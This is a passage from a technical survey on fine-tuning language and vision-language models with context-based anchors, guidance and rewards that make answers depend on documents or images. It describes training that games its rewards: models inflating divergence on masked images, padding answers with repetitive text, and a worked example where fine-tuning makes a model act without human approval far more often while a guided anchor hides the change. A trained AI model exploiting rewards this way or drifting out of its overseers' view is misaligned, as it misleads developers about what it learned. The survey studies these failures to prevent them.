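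A developer would have to work out much of this again for documents and approvals. Zhao and colleagues used only fixed system prompts as contexts, the same for each training example, and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. A document changes with every request, and an approval may come several turns into a conversation. Either is easy to remove, but there is no single default prompt to anchor, and nobody has measured whether holding the output without a document to the original model's also protects the output with a different document.

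## Building guidance into fine-tuning

The context-ablated anchor is meant to preserve the model's output without the context. Guidance uses the same output as a baseline and amplifies the difference between it and the output with the context. Developers can also use that difference in training, either as a target for the model to imitate or as a weight on what it learns. A model that has learned to imitate guided outputs no longer needs a second run for every token. But training that changes the model's weights can change both outputs that guidance compares.

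### Teaching a model to imitate guided outputs

*DIAL* (2026) describes a method in which a frozen language model provides its own training targets. The target is the guided distribution from the earlier formula, calculated from the model's output distributions with and without an instruction. Each strength $t$ defines a different target. Nobody has to write or grade example answers, because both distributions come from the model.

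The learning happens in an adapter, a small network that edits the model's internal state at one layer. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters. The model sees only the request, while the adapter receives the instruction and the strength. Training works as follows:

1. Pick a request and an instruction, and draw 24 strengths at random between 0.5 and 2.
2. Have the model and adapter write an answer at each strength.
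3. At each token of the answer, run the frozen model with and without the instruction and calculate the guided target.
4. Adjust the adapter to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its output and the target.

The adapter learns from its own answers because, in use, it will have to continue text it wrote itself. At each token, it calculates a direction and a threshold for the model's internal state. If the state is already past the threshold, the adapter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it moves the state up to the threshold and may then rescale it.

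This gave good control over broad qualities. When the researchers asked for answers that expressed a concept, the average expression rating rose smoothly from 0.20 at $t = 0.5$ to 1.42 at $t = 2$, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.29 when the instruction was in an ordinary prompt. On seven personas not in the training data, Gemma's average score rose from 12.0 out of 100 with no instruction to 91.4 at $t = 2$, close to the 92.5 from prompting.

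Precise instructions were harder. These are Gemma's scores on IFEval, where prompting alone scored 72.8%:

| Strength | Guidance | Adapter alone | Adapter and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 19.0% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| 1.5 | 78.0% | 50.8% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 53.8% | 77.4% |

At $t = 1$, a perfect imitation would score about as well as prompting, so the 28-point gap reflects what the adapter fails to learn. The adapter works better as a supplement to prompting, and at $t = 1$ the combination beat prompting alone for five of six models. Higher strengths could still hurt, as with Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 78.0% at $t = 0.5$ to 71.2% at $t = 2$, below its 73.6% with prompting alone.

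An adapter can also learn the faults of its targets. When guidance strength rose from 1 to 2, the fluency of the guided answers fell from 1.58 to 1.27 out of 2. During training, the software keeps a token only if it ranks in the top 64 of at least one of the outputs being compared, but this cutoff can let stray tokens through.

The adapter's main benefit over guidance is speed. In software for serving language models, it retained 96% to 99% of Gemma's normal throughput, compared with 41% to 86% for guidance. Like guidance, the adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so it needs no anchor.

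### Using the contrast to assign credit

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same credit, whether it is a decisive calculation or a comma. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* uses the contrast between two prompts to give some tokens more credit than others. For a prompt $x$ and a comparison prompt $x^-$, it calculates

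$$\eta_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^-, y_{<t})\big), \qquad A_t = F(\eta_t)\, A$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, and $A$ measures how much better the whole answer did than other answers to the same prompt. $F(\eta_t)$ is the share of the answer's tokens with a smaller divergence, so the median token gets half the credit. The researchers use ranks because a few tokens, often including the first, have extremely large divergences. On a set of mathematics questions with images, ranking gave 83.1% accuracy, while scaling the raw divergences between their minimum and maximum gave 62.5%.

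On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, colors and positions, Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token, scored 0.89 with the method and 0.85 with uniform credit. On five tests of reasoning about images, the method improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points over uniform credit.

These gains don't show that the model used its images more. The best comparison prompt kept the image but asked for a wrong answer. Using a comparison prompt without the image gave 81.4% on the mathematics questions, slightly below the 82.1% for uniform credit. The differences are small, and some of the figures come from another group's runs.

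The weighting also differs from a sensitivity constraint because it doesn't reward a larger contrast. When an answer does worse than the others, training lowers the probability of its high-contrast tokens most. The weighting doesn't require guidance at generation time either, since the researchers sampled the text answers without it.

### How anchoring the guided output can hide changes

A developer who plans to use guidance after fine-tuning a model could anchor its output with context, its outputs with and without context separately, or only the guided combination that users will see. Most experiments on this choice use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which describes how to change the noisy image, and guidance combines the velocities predicted with and without the prompt.

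Let $\delta_c$ be the change in the with-context output since fine-tuning began and $\delta_\varnothing$ the change in the without-context output. For an image model, these are changes in velocity. For a language model, they are changes in log-probability. With $g$ for the guidance strength, the guided output has changed by

$$g\,\delta_c + (1-g)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

An anchor on the combination penalizes the squared size of this sum. At $g = 3$, if the output changes by $h$ with the context and by $1.5h$ without it, the sum is $3h - 2(1.5h) = 0$, so the penalty is zero even though both outputs have changed.

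The change becomes visible at other strengths. If the changes cancel at $g$, the guided output at another strength $g'$ has moved by

$$\frac{g - g'}{g - 1}\, h$$

With $g = 3$, this is $h$ when someone turns guidance off ($g' = 1$) and $-h$ when someone raises the strength to 5.

Suppose a frozen language model carries out an action 90% of the time with a human approval in the prompt and 10% of the time without one. Fine-tuning then adds 2 to the log-odds of acting with approval and 3 to the log-odds without it, so the model now acts 98.5% of the time with approval and 69% without it. At $g = 3$ the guided output is exactly the same as before, so an anchor on it would give a penalty of zero, while a context-ablated anchor would give 0.77 nats.

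The combined anchor can even encourage this kind of spread. If the task requires the with-context output to change by $h$, the penalty at $g = 3$ is $9\|h\|^2$ when the without-context output does not change, and it falls to zero as that output moves by $1.5h$. The context-ablated anchor is meant to prevent this movement.

| What the anchor holds | What can change at zero penalty |
|---|---|
| With-context output | The without-context output, and so the guided output |
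| Guided combination | Both outputs, if the changes cancel |
| Both outputs separately | Neither |
| With-context output and the difference between the two | Neither |

### When the changes cancel in practice

In *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces this cancellation in practice. They trained student models to match a teacher's guided output, which involves the same arithmetic with the teacher in place of the frozen model.

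In one experiment, the teacher was good at drawing legible text, and both models received the same inputs. Training the student to match the combination at $g = 4.5$ reduced its errors with and without the prompt. With guidance turned off, the student's text accuracy was 73.9%, close to the teacher's 75.2%.

In another experiment, the teacher also received a reference image, both with and without the text prompt, but the student never received the image. The student's error fell with the prompt but rose without it. The student had trained at $g = 2$, and its images without guidance were distorted and drifted from the reference style.

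To find out why, Li and colleagues trained students on the with-prompt output alone. This also reduced the without-prompt error in the text experiment but increased it in the reference-image experiment. Cancellation therefore depends on whether learning one output helps or harms the other. An anchor to a frozen copy resembles the text experiment because both models receive the same inputs. However, fine-tuning adds a task loss, absent from the text experiment, that is meant to move the with-context output away from the frozen model's.

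The two remedies were tested on a video model that had to follow a person's pose. The teacher saw the pose in every frame, and the student saw it only in selected frames. Training reduced the student's average error in joint position from 5.92 to 4.43 when it matched the combination of the teacher's with-prompt and without-prompt outputs, 4.20 when it matched the two outputs separately, and 4.13 when it matched the with-prompt output and the difference between the two. The teacher's error was 3.03. The choice between the remedies matters less than avoiding the combination, since the student trained on the combination also got much worse at other guidance strengths, while students trained with either remedy remained stable.

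### Guided anchors in reinforcement learning

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, nevertheless chose to anchor the combination. They note that the changes can cancel, but they want to preserve the exact output used for sampling and let its two parts adapt together. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for three rewards, either with guidance of 4.5 in sampling and in the anchor, or with no guidance in either. Image quality is the score from a model of human preferences on separate prompts:

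| Reward | Guidance when testing each version | Task score, trained without guidance | Task score, trained with guidance | Image quality, trained without | Image quality, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object composition | None / 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Legible text | 4.5 / 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Human preference | None / 4.5 | 23.52 | 23.57 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The large difference in image quality for object composition is hard to attribute to the anchor, because only one of the two models used guidance in the test. Guidance alone raises the original model's score from −0.50 to 0.92. On legible text, where both models used guidance, the guided version had a higher task score but slightly lower image quality. Cao and colleagues didn't test a version that anchored both outputs separately. They also tested the guided version only at the strength used in training,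 where any cancellation would not be detectable.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids cancellation by using a single output. It trains and samples the new model without guidance but anchors it to the frozen model's guided output. Without a reward, training just teaches the model to imitate that guided output. However, the output without a prompt remains unconstrained, and anyone who later turned on guidance would be applying it to a model that already imitates it.

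### Training along the frozen model's contrast

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) uses only the direction of the frozen model's contrast. In the paper's experiments, the change that ordinary reinforcement learning made was almost perpendicular to the change guidance would have made, at an average angle of 93.5 degrees. Turning it toward the guidance direction made the images sharper and a better match to the prompt, but lowered the reward.

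Their method, conditional contrast regularization, adds a loss term in three steps. The software takes the current model's estimate of the finished image and adds fresh noise. The frozen model then predicts the finished image from it, once with the prompt and once without. Finally, training moves the current model's estimate a small step along the difference between these two predictions. On Z-Image, an image model, they compared this with the usual KL penalty:

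| Reward used in training | Reward score, KL → contrast | Match to prompt, KL → contrast | Image quality, KL → contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 → 0.960 | 79.8 → 83.1 | 67.6 → 74.7 |
| PickScore | 0.842 → 0.830 | 82.8 → 85.3 | 65.7 → 73.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 → 0.367 | 80.4 → 85.3 | 73.6 → 76.6 |
| Several combined | 1.456 → 1.431 | 85.8 → 86.8 | 72.1 → 75.3 |

Quality improved in all four cases, though reward fell slightly in three. A KL penalty 100 times stronger didn't achieve the same result, so the direction of the constraint seems to matter as well as its strength. The benefit was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where ordinary training already kept some of the guidance direction.

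The loss is meant to preserve the contrast, but it has no term for the new model's without-prompt output, so the new model's own contrast could still change. Unlike a usual anchor, its target always lies one step ahead of the current estimate, so the pull doesn't fade once the model has moved. This may be why too high a weight is harmful. With the combined rewards, doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the match to the prompt from 86.8 to 76.2.

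### Training without guidance and adding it later

Guidance may not be necessary during training even if the finished model will use it. *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained Bagel, a model that writes text and generates images, with and without guidance, then tested both versions with guidance. Guidance produced higher-reward images during training, but the version trained without it did as well or better when tested. Leaving it out also saves computation, especially in tasks like image editing, where guidance needs at least three predictions at every step.

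Liu and colleagues used a penalty to anchor the with-prompt velocity to the original model's. Without it, the reward on test prompts rose and then fell, and images became oversaturated. They left the without-prompt output unconstrained, and guidance still worked well after fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the simplest anchor can be enough, but it comes from a single comparison on one model. The good rewards for guided images also don't show that the without-prompt output stayed the same.

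### What carries over to language models

The cancellation carries over exactly to language models, because guidance combines their log-probabilities in the same way as an image model's velocities. It is unknown whether fine-tuning a language model would produce this cancellation, since all the experiments on guided anchors used image or video models. Conditional contrast regularization has also been tested only on image or video models.

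Language models are already normally trained without guidance, but that doesn't show how well they respond to guidance afterwards. The closest evidence is the earlier finding by Mu and colleagues that guidance on system prompts helped much less after they had trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Direct evidence supports training language models to imitate guided outputs, but only for instructions and in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *DIAL* reports no tests with documents or approvals.

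For a developer who wants to change a language model's behavior only when a context is present, the context-ablated anchor remains the better choice even if guidance will follow. It keeps $\delta_\varnothing$ near zero, which rules out cancellation. The guided output then changes by about $g\,\delta_c$, so guidance at $g = 3$ roughly triples fine-tuning's changes to the with-context log-probabilities, including any mistakes. The developer therefore needs to test the model at the guidance strength planned for use and compare its unguided outputs with the frozen model's, both with and without the context.

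## Training models to need their documents and images

The context-ablated anchor preserves how a model behaves when it has no document, but it doesn't teach the model to use one. A sensitivity constraint is meant to teach this by rewarding the model when its output changes with the context. Developers may want such a constraint because ordinary fine-tuning can make models use their documents less.

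### How instruction tuning weakens the use of documents

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, and it turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that it improves a model's use of supplied text only at first. As training continued, the models relied on that text less, even though their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, so a developer who watched only the benchmarks would miss the change.

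*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the decline in models' reliance on documents to training examples whose answers the model already knows. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, a model can answer correctly from the document or from memory, and the training loss is the same either way. Training on many such examples mostly strengthens the model's use of memory.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a similar loss in a simple retrieval test. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked eight open models about it, before and after instruction tuning. Most got worse after tuning, but they improved again when the researchers left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the hidden keywords with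 the template and 95.8% without it, so tuning had not removed the ability to find them.

The researchers also estimated that only 10% to 23% of the requests in three popular training datasets required the user's text, based on a small model's attention to that text. They added a special token to only those requests during training, then to every request during testing. This is a form of conditional training, like the earlier experiment that marked medical textbooks with a sentence, but here the developer wants the token present when the model is used.

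Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the token raised accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in the passage, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The largest effect was on Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Its recall of hidden keywords rose from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its general helpfulness rating fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that the token may also pick up the style of the selected examples, especially when there are few.

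### Training with and without documents

A simpler remedy is to include more documents in the training data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned two copies of each of three models on 29,000 examples. One copy saw relevant passages during training and the other didn't. These are their average scores over 11 question sets when passages were available at test time, along with accuracy on NQ-Conflict, whose passages contradict common knowledge:

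| Base model | Average, trained without passages | Average, trained with passages | NQ-Conflict, without | NQ-Conflict, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with passages also made the models depend on them more. Lee and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 by comparing the model's internal states with and without a passage. The average similarity was 0.83 for the version trained without passages and 0.55 for the version trained with them, so a passage changed the second version's internal states more. The effect carried over to images. When the researchers built vision-language models from both versions, those based on the passage-trained version invented fewer details about pictures on most measures.

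The passage-trained models did worse when tested without passages. An experiment with false facts helps explain why. Models trained on false answers without passages memorized many of them and forgot more of what they had known than models that saw the false facts in passages did. When the answer is in the prompt, a model has less need to store it. Training with passages gives some of the protection of a context-ablated anchor without an extra loss term, but the model also learns fewer new facts.

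With a fixed amount of data, an even mix of examples with and without passages gave the best balance. Two separate models, chosen between based on whether the prompt contained a passage, did slightly better, averaging 56.7% against 55.6%. A lighter version that trained small adapters instead of full models showed a similar trend.

Results on side effects differ. Lee and colleagues found almost no change on seven tests of general language understanding, with averages of 68.2% and 68.4%. But *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that the instruction-following score of Vicuna-7B, an older assistant, fell by 37.9% after fine-tuning on tasks that depended on a context. The model's answers had become shorter, but the drop was still considerable among answers of similar length. These results are compatible because a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still follow instructions poorly.

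### Rewarding answers that depend on a document

These methods provide examples in which a document is useful, but don't measure whether the model used it. CTRL-RAG does, as part of its training reward. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, calculate how much less likely the model's own answer becomes when an important document is missing. Let $D$ be all the documents in the prompt and $D^+$ the ones that annotators marked as supporting the answer. The evidential contribution of an answer $y$ is

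$$E(y) = \log p(y \mid x, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid x, D \setminus \{d\})$$

The minimum selects the document whose removal hurts most. An answer of $T$ tokens then earns

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} E(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } E(y) > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −20 with all the documents, −35 without document A and −50 without document B. Removing document B causes the larger drop, 30, so the answer's evidential contribution is 30, and its reward is 3. An answer from memory would be about as likely with either document removed and would get no reward.

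This reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so the full method combines it with a check for correctness:

1. Give the model a question with both supporting and irrelevant documents, and sample eight answers.
2. Calculate each answer's log-probability with all the documents.
3. Remove each supporting document in turn, recalculate, and keep the lowest result.
4. Calculate $R$, then rescale it within the group so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.
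5. Multiply by 1 if the answer contains the correct one, and by 0 if it doesn't.
6. Use the result as the reward in GRPO.

Tan and colleagues started from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning and compared several rewards. The citation reward checks whether the answer cites the supporting documents. These are average accuracies over seven tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | Qwen3-30B, without |
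|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| Accuracy | 83.6 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Citations | 82.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 78.9 |
| Accuracy and citations | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Contribution alone | 83.8 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| Contribution × accuracy | 85.0 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 83.1 |

The combined reward beat the mix of accuracy and citations by 0.7 to 1.9 points. It also led by 1.0 to 2.8 points on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that the model can't answer from memory. These gains are consistent but small, and the table gives no error ranges. For the 8B model without reasoning, much of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning came from one biomedical test, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 74.8%.

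The best evidence that the model learned to use documents is the gap between its accuracy with and without them. During training, accuracy with documents rose while accuracy without them stayed about the same, so the gap didn't widen through lost knowledge. The final model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without. But the probability of its answers without the key document fell steadily. This may be partly because the content of the answers changed, since citations and quoted details are hard to predict when the document is missing.

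Rewarding text that is unlikely without a document also rewards copying the document. When the researchers didn't adjust the reward for length, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the token limit. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens, $T$, removed this incentive, but learning then stalled. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ worked in practice as a compromise, although an answer twice as long with the same contribution per token still gets a 41% higher reward.

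Adding a policy KL penalty to this reward made training collapse within 20 steps at all four penalty weights the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 0.05. They explain that the reward makes answers more likely while the penalty pulls their probabilities back toward the reference model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because every reward moves a model away from its reference. They did not try a context-ablated anchor, which would leave the model's output unconstrained when it has the documents.

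### Rewarding a response to the image

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) is a similar method for vision-language models, though it puts the divergence directly into the training objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, began by examining 200 wrong answers from a small model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the picture. GRPO rewards the final answer and gives no specific credit for looking, so they added three terms:

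$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I_{\text{mask}})\big) - \eta_1 H - \eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}$$

$I$ is the image, and $I_{\text{mask}}$ is typically the same image with 60% of its patches covered at random. Training maximizes the divergence between the model's outputs for the two images. $H$ and $H_{\text{mask}}$ are the entropies of those outputs, which measure how spread out their probabilities are. The last two terms keep both entropies low.

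The researchers applied this to GRPO and to DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no policy KL penalty. Accuracy is an average over the paper's benchmarks, and the last two columns cover those where the question reveals little about the picture:

| Model and base method | Overall, base | Overall, PAPO | Image-dependent, base | Image-dependent, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
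| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

PAPO helped in every comparison, but the largest gain is misleading because its baseline, the 7B model trained with DAPO alone, collapsed late in training. The other overall gains were between 2.0 and 2.9 points. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, about three-quarters of the gain on image-dependent tests came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. A manual check also found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO.

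Covering 60% to 80% of the image worked best, while covering all of it reduced the gain and made collapse more likely. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully black image teaches the model to respond to the presence of a picture rather than its content. The small driving model described earlier had the same problem, since it chose its actions according to whether it received an image. Random masks worked better than masks aimed at the most prominent objects.

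### Directing credit to tokens, regions and correct answers

PAPO applies its divergence term to every token, but many tokens have nothing to do with the image. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between a model's outputs with and without the image at each token of its answers. The divergence was large for a few tokens and very small for most. It was higher than average for numbers, geometric terms and other words that require seeing the image. It was lower for mentions of objects the model had invented than for mentions of objects actually in the image.

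Their method, PGPO, uses these divergences to divide the credit for each answer among its tokens. It takes $\log(1+S_t)$ of the divergence $S_t$ at each token $t$, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and rescales the results within the answer to scores between 0 and 1. Tokens that score below 0.4 get reduced credit, and those above it get up to three times the normal amount. PGPO then rescales the credits so that their sum stays the same. For three tokens with divergences of 0, 0.2 and 4 nats, the final weights are 0, 0.26 and 2.74.

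Ye and colleagues report that PGPO improved performance by an average of 18.7% across seven benchmarks and did better than both PAPO and VPPO, an earlier method that trains only on selected tokens. But in the token-credit experiment described earlier, using a comparison prompt without the image gave slightly lower accuracy than treating all tokens equally. That method used ranks instead of PGPO's threshold, and the data differed too, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

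*Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks only the part of the image needed for the answer. Another AI model, Gemini-3-Flash, was given the image, question and correct answer and drew boxes around the relevant regions. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to direct attention to these regions before it reasons. During reinforcement learning, the software then masks these regions and finds the tokens whose probabilities change most. A correct answer earns a bonus if the model's attention to the image is more than twice as high at those tokens as at the others.

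| Training method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| VPPO | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 43.9 | 51.3 |

For the 7B model, the attention bonus accounted for 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained over GRPO. Attention is unreliable evidence that a model uses its input, as the Llama-2 experiment with shuffled labels showed, and a model could also earn this bonus by reducing other tokens' attention to the image. DynaMath, a behavioral test, provides better evidence. It pairs each question with ten versions of the picture and gives credit only if all ten answers are right. Faithful-MR1 scored 26.8%, compared with 22.2% for GRPO.

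A further analysis suggests that the model learned to use the visual information it picked up. Compared with VPPO, Faithful-MR1 mentioned fewer of the relevant visual facts (61.3% against 65.1%) but carried a larger share of those it mentioned correctly into its reasoning (66.7% against 62.9%). At the highest attention weight for either stage, the 3B model was less consistent across versions of a picture than it was with a weight of zero.

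### How a model can inflate the divergence

KL divergence has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without using the evidence any better. The earlier two-answer example also applies when an image is masked instead of a document being removed. Each tenfold fall in the right answer's probability on the masked image adds about 2 nats to the divergence, while accuracy on the real image stays at 90%.

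The published formula for PAPO may make this easier. The standard estimate of the divergence from a sampled token is $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the token's probability under the masked image divided by its probability under the original. The paper inverts this ratio. For a token with a probability of 0.9 under the original image and 0.01 under the masked one, the standard estimate is 3.5, while the paper's formula gives 84.5. It isn't clear which version the experiments used.

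The damage extended beyond the masked image. A collapsed 7B model began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning about ordinary pictures. Entropy rose on both the original and masked inputs, and the reward for correct answers fell. Larger models were more fragile. A weight of 0.02 was safe for the 3B model but caused the 7B model to collapse when it was trained without entropy terms. At 0.04, even the 3B model collapsed, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%.

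Wang, Guo and colleagues tried four ways to stabilize the 7B model:

| Addition to PAPO | Did it prevent collapse? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger policy KL penalty | Yes | 60.4 |
| Low entropy on the original image | Yes | 61.1 |
| Low entropy on the masked image | No, only delayed it | – |
| Low entropy on both | Yes | 61.7 |

GRPO alone scored 58.8%, so all three successful remedies still improved on it. But entropy terms can only prevent inflation that makes the output more random. In the two-answer example, when the probability of the right answer on the masked image falls from 10% to 1%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06 nats while the divergence more than doubles. A model can therefore satisfy both terms by giving confidently wrong answers on masked images. The entropy terms also push the model toward confidence when evidence is missing, which is when a developer might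 want it to hesitate.

GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, doesn't solve the problem either, because the divergence term in PAPO's objective is outside the clipped part. A rise in the share of tokens that reach the limit is still useful as an early warning of collapse.

A stop-gradient on the masked output would give the partial protection described earlier. CTRL-RAG and PGPO have a similar safeguard because they use the contrast only to calculate a reward or weight, which training treats as a fixed number. But CTRL-RAG can still reinforce the wrong kind of answer, as its long, repetitive outputs showed.

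Correctness gates prevent wrong answers from receiving credit for depending on the evidence. They don't measure how well a correct answer used the evidence, and they require an answer key. They may also discard useful examples. CTRL-RAG gives a reward of zero to the answer with the lowest contribution in each group, so a correct answer can receive no more reward than a wrong one. In one comparison, multiplying contribution by accuracy gave a higher average score on question answering than adding them (83.7 against 82.7), but a slightly lower score on PRGB (79.3 against 80.0).

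A context-ablated anchor would address inflation more directly by training the model to match the frozen model's output on the masked image. In the two-answer example, if the frozen model gives the right answer 10% of the time on the masked image, a perfectly anchored model can reach a divergence of at most 2.30 nats, and only by always answering correctly with the full image. But with a real vocabulary, the model would maximize divergence by putting all its probability on the token that was least likely on the masked image, which may be nonsense, so the anchor would still need a correctness gate. None of these image experiments tested the combination.

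### Checking that the answer follows the evidence

Meaningful changes to an image can distinguish real use of the image from inflated divergence. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 pairs of pictures that share a question but have different correct answers. The pictures in a pair might differ in the number of objects or the angle of a mirror. Making a model's output erratic on damaged pictures would not help it answer correctly for both pictures in a pair.

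The researchers also measured a collapse rate. Among pairs where the model got at least one answer right, this is the share where it gave the same answer to both pictures:

| Model | Both answers right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| Five versions of it trained to use image tools | 7.1–10.6% | 42.6–53.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
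| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

The strongest models usually detected the change, but giving a small model tools for inspecting images barely helped. A low collapse rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kimi K2.6 rarely repeated its answer but got both answers right on fewer than half the pairs. Some models also changed their answers when only an irrelevant part of the picture changed. GPT-5-mini did this 40% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

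A model can make less use of new evidence after it has given an answer earlier in the conversation. When Qwen3.6-Plus saw each picture separately, its collapse rate was 6.8%. When the second picture followed its answer to the first, it repeated that answer 39.2% of the time. The two rates are defined slightly differently, but the increase is large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed, from 10.1% to 11.4%. A developer who trains on single questions therefore needs to test conversations too.

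Zhu and colleagues also explored a training reward based on the divergence after masking the critical region. Their main comparison did not include models trained with PAPO, PGPO or Faithful-MR1, so it does not test whether those methods improve the response to changed evidence.

### When the supplied evidence is wrong

A model trained to rely on its documents may also rely on them too much. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes training on passages that contradict what the model remembers, so that it must follow the text. This is an effective way to make memory insufficient, which was also the purpose of the altered passages in the earlier name-substitution experiment. But if the target is always the passage's answer, the model can reach a low loss by finding the relevant phrase and copying it, without learning to judge whether the passage is plausible.

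Tests that require more than finding an answer in the text can help distinguish copying from broader reading ability. DROP, for example, requires arithmetic, sorting or counting. Wang, Bai and colleagues' indicator token raised SQuAD scores by an average of 1.6 points but DROP scores by only 0.3, so it seems to have helped the models find answers more than reason about the text. Lee and colleagues' training with passages raised DROP scores by 4.9 to 18.6 points, which suggests that training with documents can teach more than copying.

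The experiments tested different kinds of context, with the following gains in percentage points:

| Method and comparison | Relevant context | Context at odds with memory | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator token, against ordinary tuning | 0.2 to 2.9 on SQuAD | Not tested | Recall from unrelated text held steady or rose in eight of nine cases |
| Training with passages, against training without | 3.8 to 6.3 on average | 11.6 to 21.0 on NQ-Conflict | Not tested |
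| CTRL-RAG, against an accuracy reward | 1.4 to 3.4 on average | 1.0 to 3.0 on PRGB | Mixed with relevant documents, no separate score |
| PAPO, against GRPO or DAPO | 2.0 to 8.2 on average | Not tested | Similar or better on text questions with a picture of random noise |

The methods in the table can't be ranked because their models and tests differ. In the tests where context conflicts with memory, following the context counts as success, and none of the four studies gives credit for rejecting a false document. Ordinary models are already poor at this, as Jiang and colleagues' experiments on guidance showed.

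CTRL-RAG's reward doesn't correct this. Suppose annotators mark a false document as supporting, and the model samples two answers, one that repeats the document's error and one that is right from memory. The wrong answer depends heavily on the document but gets zero reward because it fails the accuracy check. The right answer passes the check but also gets zero, because it has almost no evidential contribution. Training therefore doesn't favor either answer, and without the accuracy check it would favor the wrong one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't handle cases where the document is wrong and the model's memory is right.

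Choosing between two models according to whether a document is present has the same weakness, because a false document would send the question to the model that relies more on documents. A developer could instead train on both true and false documents and reward the correct answer in each case. But the model would then need a way to distinguish them, such as the document's source, a second document or what it has already learned. If it relies on what it has already learned, it may reject a document that corrects outdated information, and documents are often supplied to make such corrections.

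## Training the answer to depend on the written reasoning

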